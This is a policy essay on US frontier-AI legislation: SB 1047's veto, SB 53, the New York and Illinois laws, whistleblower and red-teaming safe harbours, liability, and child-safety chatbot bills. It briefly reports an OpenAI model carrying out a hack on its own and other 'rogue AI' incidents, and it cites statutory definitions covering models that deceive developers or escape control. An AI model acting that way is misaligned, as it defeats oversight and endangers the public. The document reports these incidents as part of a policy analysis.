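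The agency had to update the threshold every year and consider the open-source community's views, but it did not have to raise the threshold. Mozilla thanked Wiener for many of the changes and repeated this objection after the bill passed. It asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives that address concrete AI risks".

Mozilla gave too little weight to the bill's $100 million condition, which the agency could not change. As computing became cheaper, a university could train a model with 10^26 operations for far less than that, and the bill would not apply to the university. Start-ups had more reason to worry, since Andreessen Horowitz said that several it had funded had each raised well over $100 million for training.

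The R Street coalition made the opposite complaint, that if one company spent just over $100 million on a model, a competitor could train an equally capable one for less six months later and have no duties under the bill. This is a better objection, and it applies to any threshold based on cost.

### Who answers for a stranger's changes?

Open-source developers were most concerned about being held liable for what other people did with their models. Mozilla and its partners compared this to blaming the maker of a word processor for a ransom note written with it, the same point Howard had made with the example of a pen. EFF borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that a phishing email looks like any other email, so a model can't refuse to write one without refusing to write emails at all.

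SB 1047 didn't ask developers to prevent all misuse, though these are good arguments against a law that would. Neither a ransom note nor a phishing email is a critical harm in itself. The August amendments also made clear that a developer would be responsible only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. According to Calvin, a developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

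The bill divided responsibility between the original developer and anyone who fine-tuned the model. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The June version had only the computing condition, and Wiener added the cost condition to protect open-source developers.

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million and publishes the weights. A stranger then downloads the model and fine-tunes it. At the company's price per operation, $1 million buys 10^24 operations.

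| Stranger spends | Operations | Conditions met | Who has the developer's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10^23 | Neither | The original company |
| $20 million | 2 × 10^25 | Cost only | The original company |
| $40 million | 4 × 10^25 | Both | The stranger, for the new model |

Supporters tended to describe the threshold as $10 million. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice wrote that responsibility would pass to anyone who spent more than that on fine-tuning (*Setting the Record Straight*). At the prices in this example, though, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so someone who spent $20 million would not take over responsibility. The $10 million condition would matter only after the price of computing had fallen by two-thirds.

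Even at $40 million, the original company would still have some responsibility. Before training its own model, it would have to explain how its tests would address the possibility of someone using the model to create another dangerous one.

The cheapest case is the most realistic, since removing safety training takes little computing, as the experiment on Llama 2 showed. Suppose the stranger spends $100,000 removing the model's refusals, and a criminal uses the modified model to cause $600 million in damage to a power grid. The stranger has no duties under the bill, although other laws might apply. To hold the company liable under the bill, the attorney general would have to show that it had failed to take reasonable care and that its model had materially enabled the attack.

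The company would have a strong defence if it had tested the model with its refusals removed before release and found that it gave attackers little help, but a weak one if it had tested the model only with its refusals intact. The maximum fine for a first violation would be $20 million, a tenth of the cost of training, and the company might also have to pay damages.

The final text also appears to contain a drafting error. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the $100,000 version, so the duties on derivatives would not apply to the cheap modifications that most people make. The company would still have duties for the model it had published, and a court might have corrected the mistake, but open-source developers had reason to complain that the rule affecting them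 most was unclear.

The amendments did not resolve the main disagreement. The R Street coalition had warned that the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. The bill would still have let a company publish a large model that was harmless even with its refusals removed. But if a model without refusals could give substantial help with a mass-casualty attack, the company could not safely publish it unless the model had safeguards that strangers couldn't remove. As models became more capable, more of them would probably fall into this category. The sponsors saw this as a reason for the bill, while the open-source groups saw it as a threat to the way they worked.

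### Opposition from Congress

Lofgren's letter was probably more awkward for Wiener than the investors' complaints, because she was a fellow California Democrat with experience of AI policy. She argued that the science of testing was not yet mature enough to base legal requirements on. She also cited the federal government's recent advice not to restrict open weights yet, and she preferred laws against existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener replied that the largest companies had already promised to do such testing, and that California's legislature was considering about 30 other AI bills, several of them on the problems she had named.

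Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August with serious concerns about the bill. After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the new public reporting and said they would support the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but they still opposed the bill. They argued that if California restricted dangerous open models, developers could publish them from another state and Californians could still download them. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials needed to make weapons, much as Bostrom and Howard had proposed for biology.

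Their point about other states was weaker than it seemed. Wiener had told Lofgren that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, and a developer spending $100 million on a model would hardly want to stop doing business there. The bill would have been harder to apply to a foreign developer with no business in the state.

### The vote and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate approved the amended version the next day. Nine senators voted against it, compared with one in May, so opposition had grown despite the amendments.

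Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave three main reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Second, it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Third, it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

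Newsom rejected two of the opponents' other arguments, agreeing with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and saying that the state had a role to play. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* quotes a letter in which OpenAI had argued that frontier models were a matter for the federal government. Newsom thought a California-only law might well be justified, and a year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53.

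The message does not mention open source, free speech or the customer checks. Its first reason resembles an argument the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had made in the spring, that the bill treated size as a measure of risk and missed small but dangerous models. It would be an odd argument for an open-source group, because a law that covered smaller models would affect many more open-source developers. The second reason is closer to the views of EFF and Mozilla, which both preferred rules aimed at concrete harms, but the business groups and the R Street coalition also objected to regulating the model itself.

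Newsom may have had reasons he did not state. The open-source groups made it easier to oppose the bill without appearing to side with large technology companies. Lofgren and Eshoo cited Mozilla's joint statement on openness in their letter. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

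Corporate opposition to the bill is hard to separate completely from opposition by open-source developers. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched with members including Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, called for a veto, arguing that the bill would burden open-source developers. Meta had a commercial interest in that argument, but Mozilla and EleutherAI had their own reasons to make it.

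Open-source developers clearly influenced the text. Wiener said he had made significant changes for them (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*), and the limit on shutdown and the cost condition for fine-tuning both addressed their complaints. They probably had less influence on the veto, which business groups, investors, OpenAI and prominent Democrats also wanted and which Newsom justified on other grounds. EFF seems to have had little effect on the text or the veto. The one objection that came mostly from EFF, about the privacy of cloud customers, led to at most a minor concession.

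## 2025: Transparency, whistleblower and liability rules after SB 1047

After he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead a working group on regulating frontier models. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design their own safety practices and explain them publicly, and outsiders would get ways to check them. It also recommended that legislators focus on marginal risk.

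Wiener rewrote SB 53, a smaller bill, to put many of these recommendations into law. He describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large.

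SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

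Each large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it uses, whether outsiders test them, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, but the developer must follow what it has published. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

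All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the duty to report applies only if someone has died or been hurt, a catastrophe has happened, or the model has deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

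The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster that EFF had wanted SB 1047 to focus on. The consortium starts work only if the legislature funds it, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. So a large company must produce the same reports for an open-weight model as for a closed one. But the law does not forbid any release, and its security provisions cover only weights that the company has not released. It also omits the shutdown duty and customer checks that were in SB 1047.

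In the earlier power grid example, a criminal used a modified open-weight model to cause $600 million in damage. SB 1047 could have made the company that published the weights pay if it had been careless. Under SB 53, the attack does not qualify as a catastrophe, because the damage is below $1 billion and a person directed the attack, and the company would not have to report it if nobody was hurt.

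### The laws in New York and Illinois

In June 2025, before SB 53 was finished, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a tougher bill. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, and signed the final text on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes one large remaining difference. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

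Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The fines and dates in the table come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the deadline for incident reports from *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*.

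| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Full duties fall on | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow own framework | Publish and follow own framework | Publish and follow own framework |
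| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees only | Existing state law | Employees |
| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

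For open-source developers, the most useful clause may be New York's exclusion of companies that only use, host or build on other people's models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that such companies are not frontier developers. Hugging Face can therefore host a covered model without taking on its developer's duties. California's definition has a similar effect because it depends on the computing power a person uses to train a model. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it on a few rented chips stays far below the threshold.

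### Where the critics of SB 1047 stood

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's register of positions for its 11 September 2025 hearing on SB 53 lists more than fifty supporters. They include AI safety groups, trade unions, the University of California, several children's organisations and Anthropic. Oakland Privacy and the Public Interest Privacy Center also backed the bill, as did The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers. The opponents were nearly all business associations.

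EFF, the ACLU, CDT, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI appear on neither side of the register. These groups had less reason to fight SB 53, which had dropped the customer checks that worried EFF and the duties over other people's copies that worried Mozilla. But a group may also stay off a register because it is content, busy or internally divided, because it comments elsewhere, or because it dislikes a bill too little to spend effort on it. The committee warned that the last amendments had arrived only days earlier and that some groups might not have updated their positions. The open-source coalition of 2024 did not formally oppose SB 53 at this hearing, but its absence from the register can't fairly be cited as an endorsement.

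Meanwhile, business groups had adopted one of the open-source developers' arguments. In a letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked the legislature to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unrelated people have substantially modified, mentioning open-source models in particular. The legislature passed the bill without this clarification. The groups also objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too and giving China's DeepSeek as an example. But accepting this objection would have imposed the full set of duties on small open-weight developers, whom the threshold protects.

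The sponsors of SB 53 were also looking for allies outside the debate about catastrophic AI risk. Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) compares AI to social media and argues that children would have been safer if social media had faced basic transparency rules from the start.

### When disclosure suits open-source developers

Disclosure is the easiest of the measures for open-source developers to accept, because it leaves them free to publish and doesn't require them to control how others use their models. Many already write the kind of documentation SB 53 requires, and the law lets a company meet the duty with the "model card" it would have released anyway. Disclosures are also more useful when the weights are public, because outsiders can check them. If a company reports that its open model gives little help with pathogens, an outside laboratory can repeat the test, but testing a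 closed model depends on whatever access the company gives.

But disclosure can be a heavy burden, depending on what the law requires. Another California bill, AB 412 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted works in their training data and to answer copyright owners who asked whether their work was there. EFF (2025) opposed the bill in *California's A.B. 412*, arguing that small developers had no practical way to match billions of scraped items against copyright registrations, so a bill presented as transparency would leave the field to companies rich enough to comply or to buy licences. The bill stalled in July 2025, and Bauer-Kahan held it over to the next year.

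EFF's objection to AB 412 seems right whatever one thinks of copyright, because the work of complying would have grown with the dataset, however small the team. A developer would have had to establish a legal fact about each of a very large number of files, whereas under SB 53 a company describes its own decisions, which it already knows.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A month earlier, the news site Vox had revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The signatories asked companies to drop such agreements, to let staff report dangers anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not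 to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

SB 53 partly fixes this. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if their employer has broken no law. Every employee can report a violation of SB 53, such as a company ignoring its own framework or misleading the public about it. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

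The whistleblower protections have large gaps. The legislature removed contractors from the bill late in the process, though companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. In the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders who might reveal proprietary information. He accepted some of the concern, saying that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the protection unfairly. The Institute for Law & AI finds other problems. An employee who foresees 49 deaths falls below the law's threshold, while New York's general whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, a tiny amount for a company with $500 million in revenue, although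 a lawsuit could cost it more.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced it in the House. It would protect contractors, former employees and current staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, and workers could not waive its protection in an employment contract. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for such laws across all industries, backed it.

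Whistleblower protection has drawn support from people who disagree about most other parts of these bills. It does not restrict anyone's software or collect data on users. Lofgren and Eshoo opposed SB 1047 but said they would support its whistleblower clauses. The main objection in California came from employers. The Chamber of Commerce and its partners said existing law was enough, and that "catastrophic risk" was too subjective for anyone to know when a report was protected. Their objection to the wording is reasonable, but it also supports using the simpler federal test.

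### A safe harbour for outside testers

Whistleblower laws do little for people outside a company who find a fault in its models. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon usually breaks the company's terms of service, and the company can close the account or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies for a legal commitment not to sue researchers who tested models in good faith and disclosed their findings responsibly, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for that work. They suggested that independent reviewers, such as universities, decide who counts as a good-faith researcher, since a company might abuse that power.

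More than 350 researchers, lawyers, journalists and advocates signed an accompanying open letter. The paper's authors came from both sides of the wider argument. They included Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that controls on models can prevent misuse; Percy Liang of Stanford; and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI.

None of the state acts includes a safe harbour for outside evaluators. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a related exemption for generative AI research from the law that film studios had used against Eric Corley. It reasoned that the main obstacles were closed accounts and terms of service, which an exemption from copyright law would not remove. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favoured a safe harbour, but SB 53 doesn't contain one. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding security flaws, published a standard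 safe-harbour promise that AI developers can choose to adopt.

People who study open-weight models need such promises much less, because they don't depend on an account that a company could suspend. For closed models, a safe harbour may be the easiest way to provide the verification in "trust but verify". But the promise has to depend on testers handling their results carefully, because obtaining working instructions for a pathogen creates a danger even when it happens in a test.

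### Liability for what strangers do

Under SB 53 alone, a company can write a weak framework, follow it and pay nothing when its model contributes to a disaster. Liability appeals to AI safety groups because a company that had to pay for the harm would have a reason to look for dangers that legislators had not thought of, and the state would not need to license anyone.

The same liability rule burdens some developers much more than others. Suppose a release has one chance in a thousand each year of contributing to a $1 billion disaster for which a court would hold the developer responsible. The expected cost is $1 million a year. A company with 10 million subscribers can cover that by charging each one ten cents a year, and it can also monitor for misuse and cut off users who misuse the model. A non-profit that gives its weights away has no subscribers to charge and no way to cut anyone off.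 Liability would also serve victims poorly, since the non-profit could never pay $1 billion. A legislature could require insurance, but insurers would then decide who may publish.

Slater, who wants duties to depend on what each party knows and controls, cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as a precedent. The Act largely exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity and gives lighter duties to the foundations that look after important projects. He also cites Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on how people deploy a model as well as on the model itself. This is persuasive for most harms, but less so when a developer had good evidence before release that its model could help with a mass-casualty attack, because the developer controls the decision to publish, even if it controls nothing afterwards.

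The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Individuals, states and the U.S. attorney general could sue a developer in federal court over a defective design or a failure to warn. A company that deploys someone else's model would take on liability if it substantially modified the model or deliberately misused it. That gives developers of open-weight models some protection when others modify their work, but a court would have to decide whether they remain liable after someone removes a model's refusals, a change that is inexpensive and widely expected. The bill would also limit the use of contracts to escape liability. Nearly every open-source licence provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability, so volunteers would want to know whether that disclaimer still protected them.

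California has chosen a milder approach in SB 813, which lets the state approve private auditors that companies may hire if they wish. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues. An audit can therefore help a careful company in court, but it doesn't give the company immunity.

### The first year of SB 53

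The first official figures on SB 53 are due in January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must give the legislature anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. The assessments from autumn 2026 therefore mostly concern the law's design.

Two think-tank reports were fairly favourable to the transparency rules. John Bailey's report for AEI, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, calls SB 53 a critical first step and credits it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. It also says California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Its writers know the law well but are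 hardly neutral. Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report, and Cuéllar, who co-led the group, has since joined Anthropic.

SB 53 did not cover the hack that an OpenAI model carried out on its own in July 2026, and Wiener called that omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Earlier drafts had defined incidents more broadly, but the legislature narrowed several categories to events that actually caused harm. The same round of amendments removed the audits and cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

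Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. Nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments. A company can announce that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks", or drop a promise by publishing a new framework. SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use, and it gives the state no emergency powers. Illinois's audits will address the first complaint from 2028. The others accurately describe what the legislature gave up to get a law that Newsom would sign, and Newsom has said that it "does a little, not enough".

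On 18 September 2026, after the rogue AI incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a revival of parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed. The agencies had two months to make recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors based inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. On 18 November the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Any new duties that need a statute will take time. Moses explains that a California bill normally takes effect the following January, unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to treat it as urgent.

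## 2025 and 2026: Child-safety laws, chatbots and age checks

Many of the organisations that backed SB 53 work mainly to protect children. The signatories of a letter that Encode AI published in support of the bill included Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action, Suicide Awareness Voices of Education and Common Sense Media, which rates films, games and apps for families. In New York, ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, wrote to Governor Hochul asking her to sign the RAISE Act. Some of the signatories had lost children to "the harms of AI chatbots and social media", according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*.

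AI safety groups have supported child-safety bills. EFF, the ACLU and FIRE oppose some of the most prominent ones, mainly because they expect these bills to make adults as well as children prove their age online.

### Why AI safety groups joined the campaign

Child safety is popular with voters of both parties. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 71 per cent of American adults wanted social media companies to verify users' ages. CBS News' *Fears about kids' online safety unite Democrats and Republicans* describes growing momentum in Washington for a crackdown.

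The harms are also easier to describe than a catastrophe that has not happened. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. According to *Youth advocates push for California chatbot regulation* (Pluribus News), youth groups campaigning for a California bill cited a 16-year-old who died after developing "deep emotional dependency" on chatbots and the 14-year-old whose mother brought the *Garcia* case.

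The two movements also depend on some of the same legislators. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed licensing AI developers in 2023, later introduced a bill to keep companion chatbots away from children. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan wrote a similar bill in California and chaired the committee that reviewed SB 53.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The ban was a common threat to the movements because it would have blocked both chatbot laws and frontier laws. Encode AI (2025) announced that it was leading more than 140 organisations in opposing the ban, together with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation was among the lead signatories of a letter headed by Common Sense Media. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

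Encode began in 2020 as a youth organisation, so its interest in children is not only tactical. But the alliance has clearly helped the frontier bills, because a legislator who doubts that AI could escape human control may still listen to a bereaved parent.

### The bills and their status

| Bill | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), Senate | Social media platforms must take care to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and depression | Committee approved it in August 2026; no agreement with the House by October |
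| KIDS Act, House | Platforms need "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, plus parental controls | House passed it in June 2026 |
| GUARD Act, Senate | AI companies must verify ages and keep companion chatbots from minors | Committee approved it in April 2026; no floor vote known |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots must respond to signs of suicidal thinking, with extra protection for known minors | In force since January 2026 |
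| California AB 1064 | No companion chatbots for minors unless harm is not foreseeable | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |

An earlier version of KOSA passed the Senate in 2024 with 91 votes but never got a vote in the House. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the new version on 5 August 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), despite free-speech and privacy concerns that civil-liberties groups had raised for years (Common Dreams, 2026, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns*). Blumenthal then asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that members of both chambers treat KOSA's duty of care as a red line. Representative Erin Houchin wants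 the final package to ban social media accounts for children under 16.

The House passed its own KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. In March, when the bill was still in committee, Encode, parents' groups, the American Federation of Teachers and others had complained in a letter published by The Tech Oversight Project (2026) that "every provision we fought for has been stripped or disclaimed". A later compromise added privacy protections for minors and let states pass stricter laws, but did not add the duty of care.

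The GUARD Act is much stricter about age. Companies would have to require accounts, verify users' ages with government ID or a comparable method, and repeat the check periodically, according to Barchart. The bill would also ban companions that simulate relationships with minors, make it a crime for a company's chatbot to solicit a minor to commit self-harm, and require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously (Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026)). The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil-liberties and privacy groups consider its language too broad.

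Encode also supports Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which would give parents more control over their children's use of chatbots. Encode's co-director Sunny Gandhi called the bill "a smart, bipartisan step forward" in a Senate Commerce Committee release (2026). EFF opposes it, arguing in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) that families should not all have to follow the same approach.

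In California, Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064 and Encode supported it (Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*). The bill would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child, for example by encouraging self-harm. Rogers (2026) compares this to a ban until the product is proved completely safe. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it could lead to a total ban on minors using such products. He signed SB 243, which child-safety groups had come to regard as too weak. SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies that know a user is a minor must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and guard against sexually explicit material.

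Child-safety groups disagree on how far to work with AI companies. In January 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a joint ballot measure on chatbots for children, and two other groups that had sponsored AI laws told legislators the measure would shield companies from accountability, according to LAist. Two months later Common Sense Media backed a new chatbot bill from Bauer-Kahan and two colleagues (*Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI*, 2026). McQue found that technology companies were helping to draft state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for some of their main products.

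### How a duty to minors becomes a check on everyone

A company that has special duties to minors needs to know which of its users are minors, so it has to check the age of every user, including adults who don't want to use anything meant for adults. Someone who has to show a passport or scan their face can no longer be sure of using the service anonymously. Some people will then stop looking for lawful information, especially on subjects such as abortion, addiction or an abusive partner.

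Age checks pose a greater privacy risk when they apply to chatbots. A pornography site may record which videos a visitor watched, but a chatbot company may hold months of a person's questions about their health and marriage. If those records are tied to an identity document, a thief or an official with a subpoena can connect them to a name. EFF raised a similar objection to the customer checks in SB 1047.

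Supporters reply that KOSA doesn't require age verification, and its text says so. Mullin, in an article carried by Techdirt, calls that disclaimer hollow because the rest of the House package penalizes platforms that fail to protect users they should have known were minors. He expects companies to collect evidence of age before anyone sues. "Most won't be able to simply trust their users", he wrote, as quoted in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

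The strength of this argument depends on the standard of knowledge in each bill. SB 243's extra duties apply only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor, so a company that hasn't asked users their age has little reason to start. That also makes the law easier to avoid. A company that could be liable for failing to notice a minor would have good reason to check ages, and the GUARD Act would require it to.

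A company could avoid age checks by giving everyone the version designed for children. That would be fine for some protections, since adults in crisis also benefit when a chatbot responds properly to talk of suicide, and telling users that the chatbot is a machine does little harm. But if a law in effect forced companies to remove sexual or disturbing material for all users, adults would lose access to lawful speech. The Supreme Court rejected that result for books in 1957, in *Butler v. Michigan*.

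FIRE objects even to duties that don't mention age. Carolyn Iodice, its legislative director, said that the government may pursue people who use a service to cause harm, but that the First Amendment does not let it redesign the places where people speak. Her reading would rule out most of KOSA, and perhaps some rules on addictive features that have little to do with any message. The ACLU also opposes KOSA, largely because it expects platforms to remove lawful material on subjects such as sexuality and mental health rather than risk liability.

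### What the courts have allowed

The Supreme Court sided with the ACLU in 1997 and 2004 against federal laws meant to keep sexual material on the internet away from children. In the second case, the Court thought filtering software on a family's computer would probably burden adults less than the law would.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled the other way in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, upholding a Texas law that required commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The ACLU helped to represent the adult-entertainment trade group that challenged the law. Justice Thomas, writing for six justices, reasoned that a state may keep such material from minors and may therefore use ordinary means to do so, such as asking for proof of age. He considered the burden on adults incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny.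 Justice Kagan and two other dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny, because adults have a right to see most of this material and the law burdened them on account of its content.

*Paxton* weakens the claim that compulsory age checks are always unconstitutional, but it concerned a narrow category of speech that states could already keep from minors. That category does not include a chatbot's help with algebra or its sympathy after an argument with a friend. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. Under these rulings, the GUARD Act's rules on sexual content look fairly likely to be upheld. Its ban on emotional companions is more doubtful, unless courts treat a simulated relationship as a product feature and not as speech, a question *Garcia* left open.

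Early rulings after *Paxton* were mixed. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit against the law continued, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. That December a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked a law requiring app stores to verify users' ages, and compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door.

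### How accurate and private the checks are

Age verification means proving an age with evidence, such as a driving licence or a bank record. Age attestation means only stating it. Age estimation falls between the two, with software guessing a user's age from their face or behaviour.

In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its tests of six programs that estimate age from a photograph of a face. On a standard set of visa photographs, the best program was wrong by about three years on average, and error rates were generally higher for women. A chatbot company that has to exclude everyone under 18 will therefore let in many 16-year-olds if it admits anyone who looks 18. Requiring ID from anyone who looks under 25 would stop most of them, but a large share of adults in their early twenties would also have to show ID.

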